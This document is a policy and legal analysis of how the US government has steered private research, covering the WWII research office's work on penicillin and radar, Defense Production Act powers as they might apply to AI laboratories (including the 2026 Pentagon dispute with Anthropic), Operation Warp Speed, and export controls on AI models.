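Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-Started*, counted 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth more than $9 billion in today's money. The contractors reported 7,910 inventions, and Gross and Sampat traced 3,137 patents to the effort, including some from the Manhattan Project. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

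### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould produced something that stopped bacteria from growing. A team at Oxford purified the substance, penicillin, ten years later, but could not make enough to test it properly on patients. The team's leader, Howard Florey, came to the United States for help in 1941. The Agriculture Department had a laboratory whose staff knew how to grow moulds in quantity, and A. N. Richards, the head of the office's medical committee, promised to speed up production.

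Richards's committee backed one group to grow more of the mould and, at the same time, another to try to make penicillin from ordinary chemicals.

To produce penicillin, the committee brought together Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, four competing drug companies that were reluctant to take part. Government scientists worked on getting more penicillin out of the mould, while the companies worked on manufacturing. Competitors that plan together and share results can be prosecuted under antitrust law, so the committee negotiated waivers for them. The companies paid for their own work. Penicillin was already known, so they could patent little except manufacturing processes, which probably made it easier for them to share what they learned.

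Nine companies, two universities and the Agriculture Department tried to make penicillin chemically. Several of the companies were already doing this research, so the Office of Scientific Research and Development gave them unpaid contracts, mainly to settle how they would share information and patents. Vannevar Bush, the office's director, controlled decisions on patent applications, and the office could make the participants license their patents to one another for a reasonable royalty. The government had imposed compulsory licences on German patent owners in the First World War, but these companies agreed to the terms in advance.

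Penicillin was so scarce at first that it had to be rationed. The companies let the medical committee organise the testing and supplied the drug, initially free and later at cost. A committee of specialists sent it free to hospitals in return for detailed reports on each patient, more than 10,000 in all. The rationing also served as a large clinical study, and its good results persuaded the military to adopt the drug widely.

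Large-scale production of penicillin needed other agencies. The War Production Board, which allocated scarce industrial materials, provided supplies, advice and some money, and recruited 20 companies. The government's Defense Plant Corporation helped to build factories. Gross and Sampat put output at 40 million units a month in 1942. By June 1945 it was nearly 650 billion a month. One patient needed about a million units, so monthly output rose from enough for 40 people to enough for about 650,000. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

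The chemists did not find a practical way to make penicillin during the war. The structure was harder to work out than expected, they had too little penicillin to experiment on, and the British and American teams did not share enough information. Paying for both methods protected against the failure of either, but it may have had a drawback, as some companies allegedly hesitated to build mould factories that a chemical process might suddenly make worthless. The chemical research still helped scientists develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

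Bush's office deserves only part of the credit. The companies financed much of the early work on production, and the office played little part in the final expansion. But it got competitors to cooperate when none of them could be sure the drug would be profitable.

### Radar

The office put most of its radar work in one place. In September 1940 a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a device that made short-wave radar practical. MIT set up a laboratory to develop it, which grew from about 20 people to nearly 4,000. The committee rejected a suggestion to divide the work among several universities because the parts of a radar set depended on one another and splitting the laboratory would have made it less efficient.

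Companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse supplied components. Manufacturers' engineers came to MIT to learn about each device and draw up plans, then built prototypes for testing before starting production. The MIT laboratory supported more than 100 different radar systems, and by 1945 the armed services had bought over $3 billion worth of radar, in the dollars of the time.

### Did the contracts change American invention?

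Gross and Sampat tested whether the effects outlasted the war. They divided the country into what they call clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, and measured what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 the office had funded. They then followed patenting in each cluster from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, the equation is:

log of a cluster's patents in a year = β for that year × log of the office's share of its wartime patents + a fixed level for the cluster + a fixed level for the year + error

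Moser and Voena used the same kind of comparison for the seized German patents. Clusters that received more wartime research had grown no differently from other clusters before 1940. Afterwards they pulled ahead, and a doubling of the office's share was associated with about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard are, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back nearly to their pre-war level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

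The Cold War could also explain the growth, since the government kept paying for military research in many of the same places. Gross and Sampat therefore controlled for the government-funded share of each cluster's post-war patents, and the result hardly changed. Neither patents that cited the wartime inventions nor the companies that had made those inventions accounted for the growth. It came largely from other companies, including new ones and some that moved into the field or the area. Gross and Sampat conclude that the contracts helped to create local concentrations of skilled people and firms, which then grew on their own. Controlling for patent funding could still miss some of the Cold War's effect, because the military also bought large amounts of finished electronics.

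The office preferred contractors in places that were already strong. The whole effect comes from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. As in Moser and Voena's study, the comparison can't measure the country's total gain, because patenting declined in clusters that did little wartime research, and some of the growth elsewhere may have come at their expense.

A further test compared American with foreign patenting. By 1970, American patents had grown over 50 percent more than foreign ones in the quarter of technologies where the office had funded the largest share. This is better evidence that the contracts moved national research towards fields such as electronics and communications, although it doesn't show what American scientists would have invented without the contracts.

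### Why not the Manhattan Project?

*Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) argues that Bush's office is usually a better model for solving urgent technical problems than the Manhattan Project, which people often call on the government to repeat. The Manhattan Project pursued one weapon for one customer. It began as one of the office's own programmes, and the Army took over the fission research in May 1943, after the office had paid for five competing ways to produce bomb material and dropped one of them. The office meanwhile ran dozens of other programmes and organised each one differently. It kept radar mostly at MIT but spread the search for malaria drugs across the country.

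Gross and Sampat think this breadth would have helped in the COVID-19 pandemic. Operation Warp Speed concentrated on vaccines, and they point out that no comparable body coordinated research on tests, treatments or safety in schools. They accept that the wartime model has limits. Bush had direct access to the president, an almost unlimited budget and few established rules to follow. The office's users were mostly military, so it could work closely with them and send scientists to the front to help them use new equipment. Climate research, by contrast, has to serve millions of private users with different needs.

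The office also gave most of its money to a few institutions. MIT, the California Institute of Technology and Harvard received 46 percent of it, and all three had senior people on Bush's original committee. The largest industrial contractor was Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of AT&T, where Jewett was a vice-president. Bush argued that speed mattered more than fairness and that these institutions could start at once. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia replied that the office had neglected small companies, independent inventors and less famous universities, and that this had slowed the research and concentrated its benefits. He also objected that companies could keep patents on work the public had paid for.

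Nearly everyone involved wanted the same side to win, and this gave companies a reason to share results with competitors and the Army that no contract could have given them. If a laboratory refused to cooperate, the office could do little except offer better terms or find another contractor.

That consent also made the arrangement easier to end. Bush shut the office down in 1947, over objections from inside it, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. He hoped that closing it would show the need for a permanent science agency. Congress did not create one, the National Science Foundation, until 1950. By then the Navy, the National Institutes of Health and the Atomic Energy Commission had taken over many of the remaining contracts. Companies that had patented their inventions under the long form kept the patents.

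## What can the Defense Production Act make a research firm do?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a research contract, which Vannevar Bush's wartime office could not do. The act covers laboratories even if they take no government money. But Congress wrote it with steel and tanks in mind, and no court has decided how far it applies to research.

The original act also let the president requisition property. Truman could have tried that power on the steel mills in 1952, but his lawyers told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too slow. Congress let it expire the next year, so officials cannot use today's act to become the owners of a laboratory, its patents or its model weights. The main powers that remain are these:

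| Power | What officials can do | Can the firm refuse? | Does the power expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated orders (Title I) | Make a firm accept a government order and fill it first | Only on certain grounds | Yes |
| Allocation (Title I) | Decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions | No general right | Yes |
| Financial support (Title III) | Offer loans, guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy | Yes | Yes |
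| Compulsory information (section 705) | Demand reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony | No | Yes |
| Agreements among competitors (section 708) | Protect approved cooperation from antitrust suits | Yes | No |

The act also bans hoarding materials that the president has named as scarce. Another permanent section, which officials administer separately, lets him block foreign purchases of American companies.

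Officials may use the Title I powers only to promote "national defense", which the act defines to cover military and energy production, space, homeland security, disaster preparation and the protection of critical infrastructure. President Biden used the act against a shortage of fire hoses in 2021 and a shortage of baby formula in 2022, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* (2026). An official could easily fit advanced AI into the act's definition.

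### How a rated order works

Suppose the Air Force orders battery tests from a private laboratory and puts a rating on the contract. A DX rating, for the most urgent programmes, outranks a DO rating, and both outrank ordinary work. The laboratory normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. If it accepts, it must put the tests ahead of its other customers' work and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. It can't charge the Air Force more than it would charge other customers for a comparable order. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, and firms routinely fill nearly all of them.

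Commerce Department regulations set out when a firm may refuse. The laboratory must reject an order that it can't finish by the delivery date, and tell the Air Force when it could finish. It must also reject one that would delay rated work of equal or higher priority. Beyond that, it may choose to reject an order if:

- the buyer won't meet the laboratory's regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item the laboratory doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform;
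- the laboratory makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years;
- the buyer is another company that makes the item or performs the service itself.

The Commerce Department can overrule these optional refusals. In January 2001, President Clinton used the act, together with a natural gas law, to make gas companies that were worried about payment keep selling to a California utility close to bankruptcy.

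A person who wilfully disobeys an order under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but its executives would care about the prison term. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

The act gives a firm that obeys some protection against claims from customers whose orders suffer as a result. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because officials had pressed it to put military work first, often without formal orders. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that the act's protection covered informal pressure too. But the government doesn't have to reimburse the firm if the product later hurts someone. Two chemical companies that said the act had compelled them to make the herbicide Agent Orange settled with veterans and sought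 reimbursement from the government. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1996.

### Allocation, money, reports and agreements

Allocation goes further than a rated order because it lets officials divide a whole supply. During the Korean War they rationed copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Under the current regulations they can make a firm reserve capacity for future government orders, limit how much of something it uses for a given purpose, or direct it to take or stop a particular action. Officials have barely used the power since the 1950s.

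Title III funding, like the wartime research contracts, requires a firm's consent. Congress wrote the title partly with research in mind, allowing loans to non-profit research corporations and for "the development of technological processes". The president must generally first determine that the support is essential to national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act's programmes since fiscal 2020, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027.

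Section 705 lets the government collect information to administer the act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department has long used it for compulsory industry surveys. Officials must first define an inquiry's purpose and check that no other agency already has the data. They must normally keep a company's confidential answers secret. Wilful refusal to answer carries the same penalties as disobeying a rated order.

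Section 708 provides a formal process for granting the kind of antitrust waivers that Bush's medical committee negotiated for the penicillin companies. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or to the government's preparations for it. Trump made such a finding on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Officials can then draft an agreement with the firms, but the attorney general must conclude that nothing less harmful to competition would work. In August 2020 the federal disaster agency, FEMA, used such an agreement to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods. Competing AI laboratories could in principle use one to share safety research, or even to agree on a pause.

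### Is research a "service"?

The act defines services to include any effort needed for the development of a "critical technology item", and the president decides which technologies are critical. Applied research towards a product therefore probably counts as a service. Theoretical work is harder to fit into the definition, though it ends with a catch-all for other national defence activities.

It matters more whether the firm sells research. A contract laboratory that tests batteries for paying customers could hardly say that it doesn't perform that service. A company that does research only for itself could say so, and AI laboratories do most of their research for themselves and sell customers access to a model.

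Even a valid order would not give officials much control over the scientists. Congress excluded contracts of employment from Title I, so the government can order a company to do the work but can't order a researcher to stay there. A firm also can't promise a discovery by a set date. The wartime office avoided this problem by asking only for a study and a report, and a rated research contract would need similar terms. The contract could give the government's project first use of the firm's computers and instruments, but officials would find it hard to prove that unwilling researchers had done less than their best.

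### Can officials demand a product the firm does not make?

FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think the government can make firms accept orders for things they don't already supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein draws on, thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and it did not. The Commerce Department's rule partly supports Baker, because by default it lets firms refuse such orders. Courts have also become sceptical of officials who claim very large powers from vague wording. But Congress plainly did mean to let the president compel some production.

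The best-known case did not settle whether the act can force a company to make a new kind of product. In March 2020 Trump told officials to use the act to get ventilators from General Motors, which had never made one. But the company was already preparing to build them with a ventilator manufacturer, and it accepted a contract worth about $489 million.

An AI laboratory that uses an unreleased model only inside the company could raise a related objection, because the rule about items for a firm's own use might let it refuse to supply the model. Officials would reply that the model is just a better version of one already on sale, and the Commerce Department could overrule the refusal.

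### Can allocation stop research?

The government has used this kind of power to stop lawful work before. In October 1942, under an earlier wartime law, the War Production Board closed gold mines so that miners and equipment would move to more useful metals. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing. Under today's allocation rules, a directive can also require a firm to stop or reduce production, or to divert its facilities to another purpose.

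The gold order, though, was meant to free scarce resources. Under Commerce Department policy, officials should use allocation only when there isn't enough of something for national defence and rated orders wouldn't fix the shortage. Computing power is often scarce, so officials could probably reserve a large share of a data centre for defence work. A laboratory that relied on that data centre would then have to slow or stop its research.

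The government would find it much harder to defend an order that halted a training run and left the chips idle because the resulting model might be dangerous. It could argue that it was protecting critical infrastructure, which the act counts as national defence. The laboratory could answer that Title I is a way to get supplies and that a safety ban needs its own law. The laboratory's argument seems stronger, but the act's wording is broad enough that a judge might side with the government, at least in the first days of a real crisis.

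Before officials can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The statute requires these findings only for civilian distribution, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition on Title I as a whole.

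### Reports on large training runs, 2023–2025

The government first used the act on AI laboratories to get information. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that relied on section 705. The order covered companies developing, or planning to develop, very capable models that could pose serious security risks. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and what happened when testers tried to make the models do dangerous things.

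Until officials wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Probably no model released by then had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, though real training takes longer.

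Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports, and the White House announced in January 2024 that the department had begun. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent regulation that would require quarterly reports and answers to follow-up questions within 30 days. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

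Republicans had called the reporting requirement overreach, arguing that Congress meant section 705 for studies of industrial capacity, not for permanent supervision of a commercial product. Defenders could reply that officials can't judge whether industry can support national defence without knowing what its most powerful systems do and whether they could be stolen. No court ruled on the question. The reports gave officials only information, because section 705 doesn't let them stop a training run, whatever a report reveals.

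### The threat to Anthropic, February 2026

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed in a memorandum that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On Tuesday, February 24, he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms or face the Defense Production Act.

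Rozenshtein wrote the next day that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which Rozenshtein considered an enormous escalation from Biden's reporting rule. The Pentagon's power would have been well established if it had wanted only faster access to the ordinary Claude. It was less clear what else the Pentagon wanted, and Rozenshtein considered two possible demands.

The more likely demand was for Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, on different terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of the product, since no customer could buy Claude without them, and that the government was therefore demanding something new. Under a rated order, Anthropic could also cite the rule that lets a firm refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department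 directs otherwise. The government would have a stronger case under the allocation power, because the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thought this wording arguably favored the government. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side was certain to win.

The more extreme demand would have been for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safeguards from the model itself. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the government could call retraining the "development" of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case a magistrate judge refused to order Apple to help, because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would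 have started from a stronger position, because the Defense Production Act explicitly grants powers of compulsion, whereas the FBI had relied on a general law about court orders. Anthropic could also have argued that training a model involves editorial choices, and that forcing it to remove the safeguards would violate the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

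Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to obey a formal order under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and within days to ask a court to block it. He also thought Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat changed the company's behaviour. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead of ordering it to do anything. The label treats a supplier as a danger to military systems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military can't do without its product. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, although a California court had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government based its June 2026 letter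 to the company on export law, not the Defense Production Act.

### Nvidia, November 2026

Nine months later the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the act to pressure Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI laboratories use. They reportedly wanted its board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, but a Pentagon official told Newsweek that the discussions "never happened" (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

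The act doesn't let the president choose a company's executives. An unnamed administration official told the Post that the act could be used to push Nvidia towards military projects, which would be less profitable. If the report is right, officials were considering threatening Nvidia with a lawful order to get a change of executives, which no order could lawfully require. The board could not have challenged the threat in court, because there would have been no order to challenge. Trump has said that he persuaded the board himself.

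An order to Nvidia might affect AI laboratories more than an order to the laboratories themselves. Putting military buyers first in line for chips would slow every laboratory waiting for delivery, and this use would be close to the act's original purpose.

### Is the act in force?

It is, but only until December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again.

The main powers, Title I, Title III and section 705, lapsed for six weeks after Congress failed to renew them by September 30, 2025. Contracts that the government had already signed remained valid, and the act's permanent sections, including section 708 and the protection for firms that obey orders, remained in force. The Pentagon could also use older laws that give military orders priority, as President George H. W. Bush did in January 1991, when the act had lapsed just before the Gulf War. Those laws mainly cover supplies for the armed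 forces, so they would be less useful against an AI laboratory with no military contract.

Congress revived the act in the spending law that ended the government shutdown on November 12, 2025, but only until January 30, 2026. The annual defence bill, passed that December, extended it to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, to December 11, came in a stopgap spending law, through a one-sentence amendment in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the House passed the law 370–48 on September 1. Trump signed it the next day.

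Government funding runs out on the same date. At the end of November Congress had not yet passed another stopgap, though Senator Mike Rounds expected one to last until February or March (Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Unless the stopgap expressly extended the act, as the September law did, the act would lapse even if the government stayed open.

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would end this run of short extensions by renewing the act until September 30, 2031. It would also confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, so Hegseth would have needed such a declaration to carry out his threat to Anthropic. Dozens of national emergencies are already in force, so how much this would restrict a president depends on how closely courts would require an order to match the emergency. A president could also declare a new emergency for AI.

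The bill would loosen spending controls by raising the cap on unspent money carried over in the act's fund from $750 million to $2 billion and dropping the requirement that Congress approve larger projects under one part of Title III. It would also set rules for buying shares in companies. A similar proposal, a June 2026 amendment to the defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026), would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. By August, no senator had introduced a companion to the modernization bill.

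## How did Operation Warp Speed steer private vaccine research?

Several drug companies were already developing COVID-19 vaccines when the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, so the government did not have to order any company to do so. Moderna had been testing its vaccine on volunteers for two months. The Defense Department and HHS ran the programme together. They wanted 300 million doses, the first by January 2021, although no company had ever developed a new vaccine in less than about four years.

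Vaccines take years partly because companies work in sequence. They test a candidate on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and usually invest in large factories only after the last trial succeeds. They wait at each step to avoid wasting money on a candidate that fails. Operation Warp Speed officials paid companies to do these steps at the same time, and accepted that the government would lose much of the money if a vaccine failed.

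### Six vaccines of three types

A vaccine candidate needed promising results from animals or early human trials to be chosen, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The candidate also had to be ready for a large trial between July and November 2020, and its manufacturer had to show that it could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

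Officials publicly backed six vaccines. All of them train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. Moderna's and Pfizer's contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making the protein. Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson) and AstraZeneca put the instructions inside a harmless virus. Novavax and Sanofi made the protein itself, an older method already used in hepatitis B vaccines.

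Backing several candidates makes it much more likely that at least one will succeed. If each of the six had an independent one-in-three chance of success, all six would fail only about 9 percent of the time. But two vaccines of the same type may fail for the same reason, so officials spread the money across types.

This would look wasteful in normal times. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, argue that overspending on research in a crisis usually costs far less than underspending. The economists Cutler and Summers estimated the cost of the pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion through 2021. The government had committed at least $20 billion to the vaccines by March 2021, and $20 billion would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by an eighth of 1 percent.

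### How the trials overlapped

One company told GAO that it reviewed its middle-stage results in three weeks before starting a large trial, a step that would normally take six months. All five companies that had begun large trials by January 2021 did so before finishing their first small ones. At least three of the six companies began testing their vaccines in people before completing certain animal studies, relying partly on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. One company skipped the search for the smallest effective dose and accepted that it might be using more vaccine than necessary.

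Government scientists also worked with the companies to make the large trials comparable. Each trial mainly tested how well the vaccine prevented COVID-19 with symptoms, but the companies counted cases differently. Pfizer counted them from seven days after the second dose and Moderna from fourteen, while Janssen counted only moderate and severe illness. One board of outside experts, appointed by NIH, monitored safety in the trials that the government funded, and Pfizer had its own board.

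The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shortened the last step. Once the health secretary has declared an emergency under drug law, the agency can authorise an unlicensed vaccine if it may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA still wanted results from a large trial, but it accepted about two months of safety data after the final dose instead of the usual six.

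### Two ways to pay

The main production awards each covered 100 million doses. GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) gives their terms:

| Company | Award | Value | When the government paid | US emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | August 2020 | $1.2 billion | At milestones along the way | December 18, 2020 |
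| Janssen | August 2020 | $1 billion | At milestones | February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | At milestones | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | October 2020 | $1.2 billion | At milestones | None |
| Sanofi | July 2020 | $1.8 billion | At milestones | None |

HHS had already given Moderna its first award, $430 million mainly for clinical trials, in April 2020, and the FDA authorised the company's vaccine eight months later. Moderna had never sold a product and could hardly have paid for a trial of 30,000 people and a stockpile by itself. The August contract set a price of $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorised the vaccine by January 31, 2021, which it did six weeks early. The government could also buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each. Moderna and the four other companies that took development money let officials into their factories in return.

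Pfizer refused development money from the American government. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to keep his scientists free of bureaucracy, though its German partner, BioNTech, took money from the German government. The American government promised Pfizer $19.50 a dose, but only for doses delivered after authorisation. Pfizer charged a higher price, as one would expect from a company that bore the risk of failure itself. The promise still guaranteed a large sale if the vaccine worked. But officials had no right to place staff in Pfizer's factories, and they knew less about its progress than about its competitors'.

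### What the contracts left out

Most of the money went through "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from the federal rules for ordinary government contracts. The government and a company can negotiate almost every term, much as Vannevar Bush's wartime office did. Moderna's production award, however, was an ordinary contract.

Agencies had committed at least $12.5 billion through these agreements for all pandemic purposes by March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021). They chose the agreements largely for speed, but this made the spending harder for the public to track. The Defense Department sent $7.2 billion through one management firm, and the federal spending database listed that firm as the recipient even though nearly all of the money had gone to five drug companies. Agencies also failed to label at least $1.6 billion as pandemic spending.

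The companies had developed the basic technology before the programme began, sometimes with earlier government help, so officials had little claim to it. The government mostly obtained manufacturing data, without the formulas or know-how. Five of the six deals included an unusual clause. If a company decided to stop making its vaccine or went bankrupt, it had to license what another firm would need to make doses for the government. Pfizer did not accept the clause.

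The clause did not apply if a company had manufacturing problems, if officials wanted a second firm to make more of a successful vaccine, or if the company raised its price on a later contract. Defense officials expected competition among vaccines to prevent price gouging. But two of the six vaccines never reached the American market, and in the summer of 2022 the government paid about $30 a dose for Pfizer's updated booster and $26 for Moderna's. The doses were new and inflation was high, so weak competition does not explain the whole price increase.

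### Compulsion for the suppliers

Officials used the Defense Production Act mainly to get materials for the vaccine makers. All six makers had rated contracts, so a supplier of disposable bags for vaccine tanks, for example, would have to fill Moderna's order before a cancer-drug company's unrated one. By September 2021 the government had placed 73 rated contracts and orders for pandemic supplies of all kinds, according to GAO. Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, counts 37 of these for vaccines, treatments and vaccine supplies.

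The vaccine companies generally welcomed the ratings. One factory had usually received certain materials within a week before the pandemic but was now waiting four to twelve weeks. Pfizer, which had kept its research apart from the government, reportedly asked for help with supplies when it negotiated its second contract in December 2020.

By early 2021 the programme's own officials said the priority ratings were beginning to crowd out producers of other medicines, including seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen, which benefited from the ratings, warned that suppliers' other customers might stockpile unnecessarily for fear of losing their place in the queue. HHS replied that the main cause of the shortages was worldwide demand, which is plausible, since companies everywhere were trying to make billions of doses with supplies from the same few firms.

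A rating moves a customer's order ahead of others without increasing supply, and it can't determine which of two vaccine makers with equal ratings is served first. The act's limit on prices for rated orders also gave suppliers less reason to expand, and Bown suggests that it may have worsened the shortages. In February 2021 the United States became the first economy outside China to make 100 million doses available, but the European Union had passed it in total production by May, and India had done so by June. By the end of the year European plants had made over 2.5 billion doses, and American plants had made about 1 billion.

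The government later removed the ratings from the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, as FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines* reported, and kept them for the others.

### Why was it so fast?

Much of the science was ready before the pandemic. The Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop mRNA technology. NIH-funded scientists studying the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS had learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise, and Moderna and Pfizer both used that method. Chinese researchers published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on March 16, before Operation Warp Speed existed. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, Gross and Sampat (2021) consider such earlier research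 crucial to the vaccines, as it had been to radar and the atomic bomb.

The rapid spread of the virus shortened the trials. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. For example, a trial that gives 15,000 people a placebo might need about 150 cases, nearly all of which will be in the placebo group if the vaccine works. It would reach that number in two months if one in 200 people in the placebo group fell ill each month, but would take 20 months if only one in 2,000 did. Infections rose steeply in the United States in the autumn of 2020, and Pfizer soon had 170 cases to analyse. Of these, 162 were in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group, so the vaccine was about 95 percent effective. The trial would have taken longer under any policy if the disease had been rare.

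The effect of the programme is harder to isolate. Pfizer took no development money and was authorised a week before Moderna, which took a great deal. Britain, China and Russia also had vaccines in use by the end of 2020. So the programme was not necessary for a fast vaccine. But Pfizer was far richer than Moderna and also had a guaranteed buyer, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a small company could have done alone.

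The programme probably made the most difference to the number of doses. The government expected 400 million from Pfizer and Moderna by the end of May 2021, half of them from Moderna. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, the State Department hurried visas for foreign technicians, and the military lent 16 quality-control staff to two plants. Even so, companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January, against an original goal of 300 million. Money spent early could also be lost. Emergent BioSolutions had to discard up to 15 million doses after workers at its Baltimore plant, one of the two that received military staff, contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's.

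Military planning worked less well once the doses left the warehouse. State officials often did not know how many they would get or when. Before vaccinations began on December 14, HHS had given states and cities only $200 million to prepare. It announced another $140 million on December 15.

Gross and Sampat find several similarities with the Second World War, including parallel projects and factories built before anyone knew what would work. They trace some of the trouble with distribution to the need to reach the whole population through separate state systems and private clinics, whereas the wartime military could order its own units to adopt what Bush's office developed. They also criticise the lack of a body to coordinate research on treatments, which let many separate teams run trials of the same malaria drug, hydroxychloroquine. They wrote in June 2021, while the programme's records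 were still mostly closed, and warned against firm conclusions.

### Willing companies and unwilling ones

Operation Warp Speed is strong evidence that a government can quickly change what willing companies do. In a few months, officials used contracts and a guaranteed market to persuade companies to build factories for products that might fail. The arrangement was also easy to end. HHS and DOD had moved the remaining work to HHS by December 31, 2021, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022). Pfizer's example shows that even a willing company, if it had enough money, could take the government's order and decline most of the supervision.

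Operation Warp Speed does not show that contracts can restrain a company that wants to continue its work. If officials had ordered Moderna to stop work under its production contract and it had carried on, the contract's stated penalty was that Moderna could not claim a payment adjustment. If the government had cancelled the contract, Moderna would still have had its vaccine, patents and staff.

Officials used an ordinary law to stop some vaccine research in 2020. A company needs the FDA's consent to test an experimental vaccine on Americans, whoever pays for the trial. After a volunteer in Britain fell ill that September, the FDA kept AstraZeneca's American trial on hold for about six weeks, while trials in other countries resumed.

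## What happened when export law was used on AI models in 2026?

For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's two most capable models off the market, using rules meant to keep American technology away from foreign militaries. No federal law that year gave officials the kind of veto over the release of AI models that the FDA has over new drugs.

### A voluntary review, ten days old

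In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and held it back from wide release. The announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asked companies with a very capable new model to let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, received it. Agencies had until August 1 to settle the details, including a classified test of hacking ability that would decide which models the order covered. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

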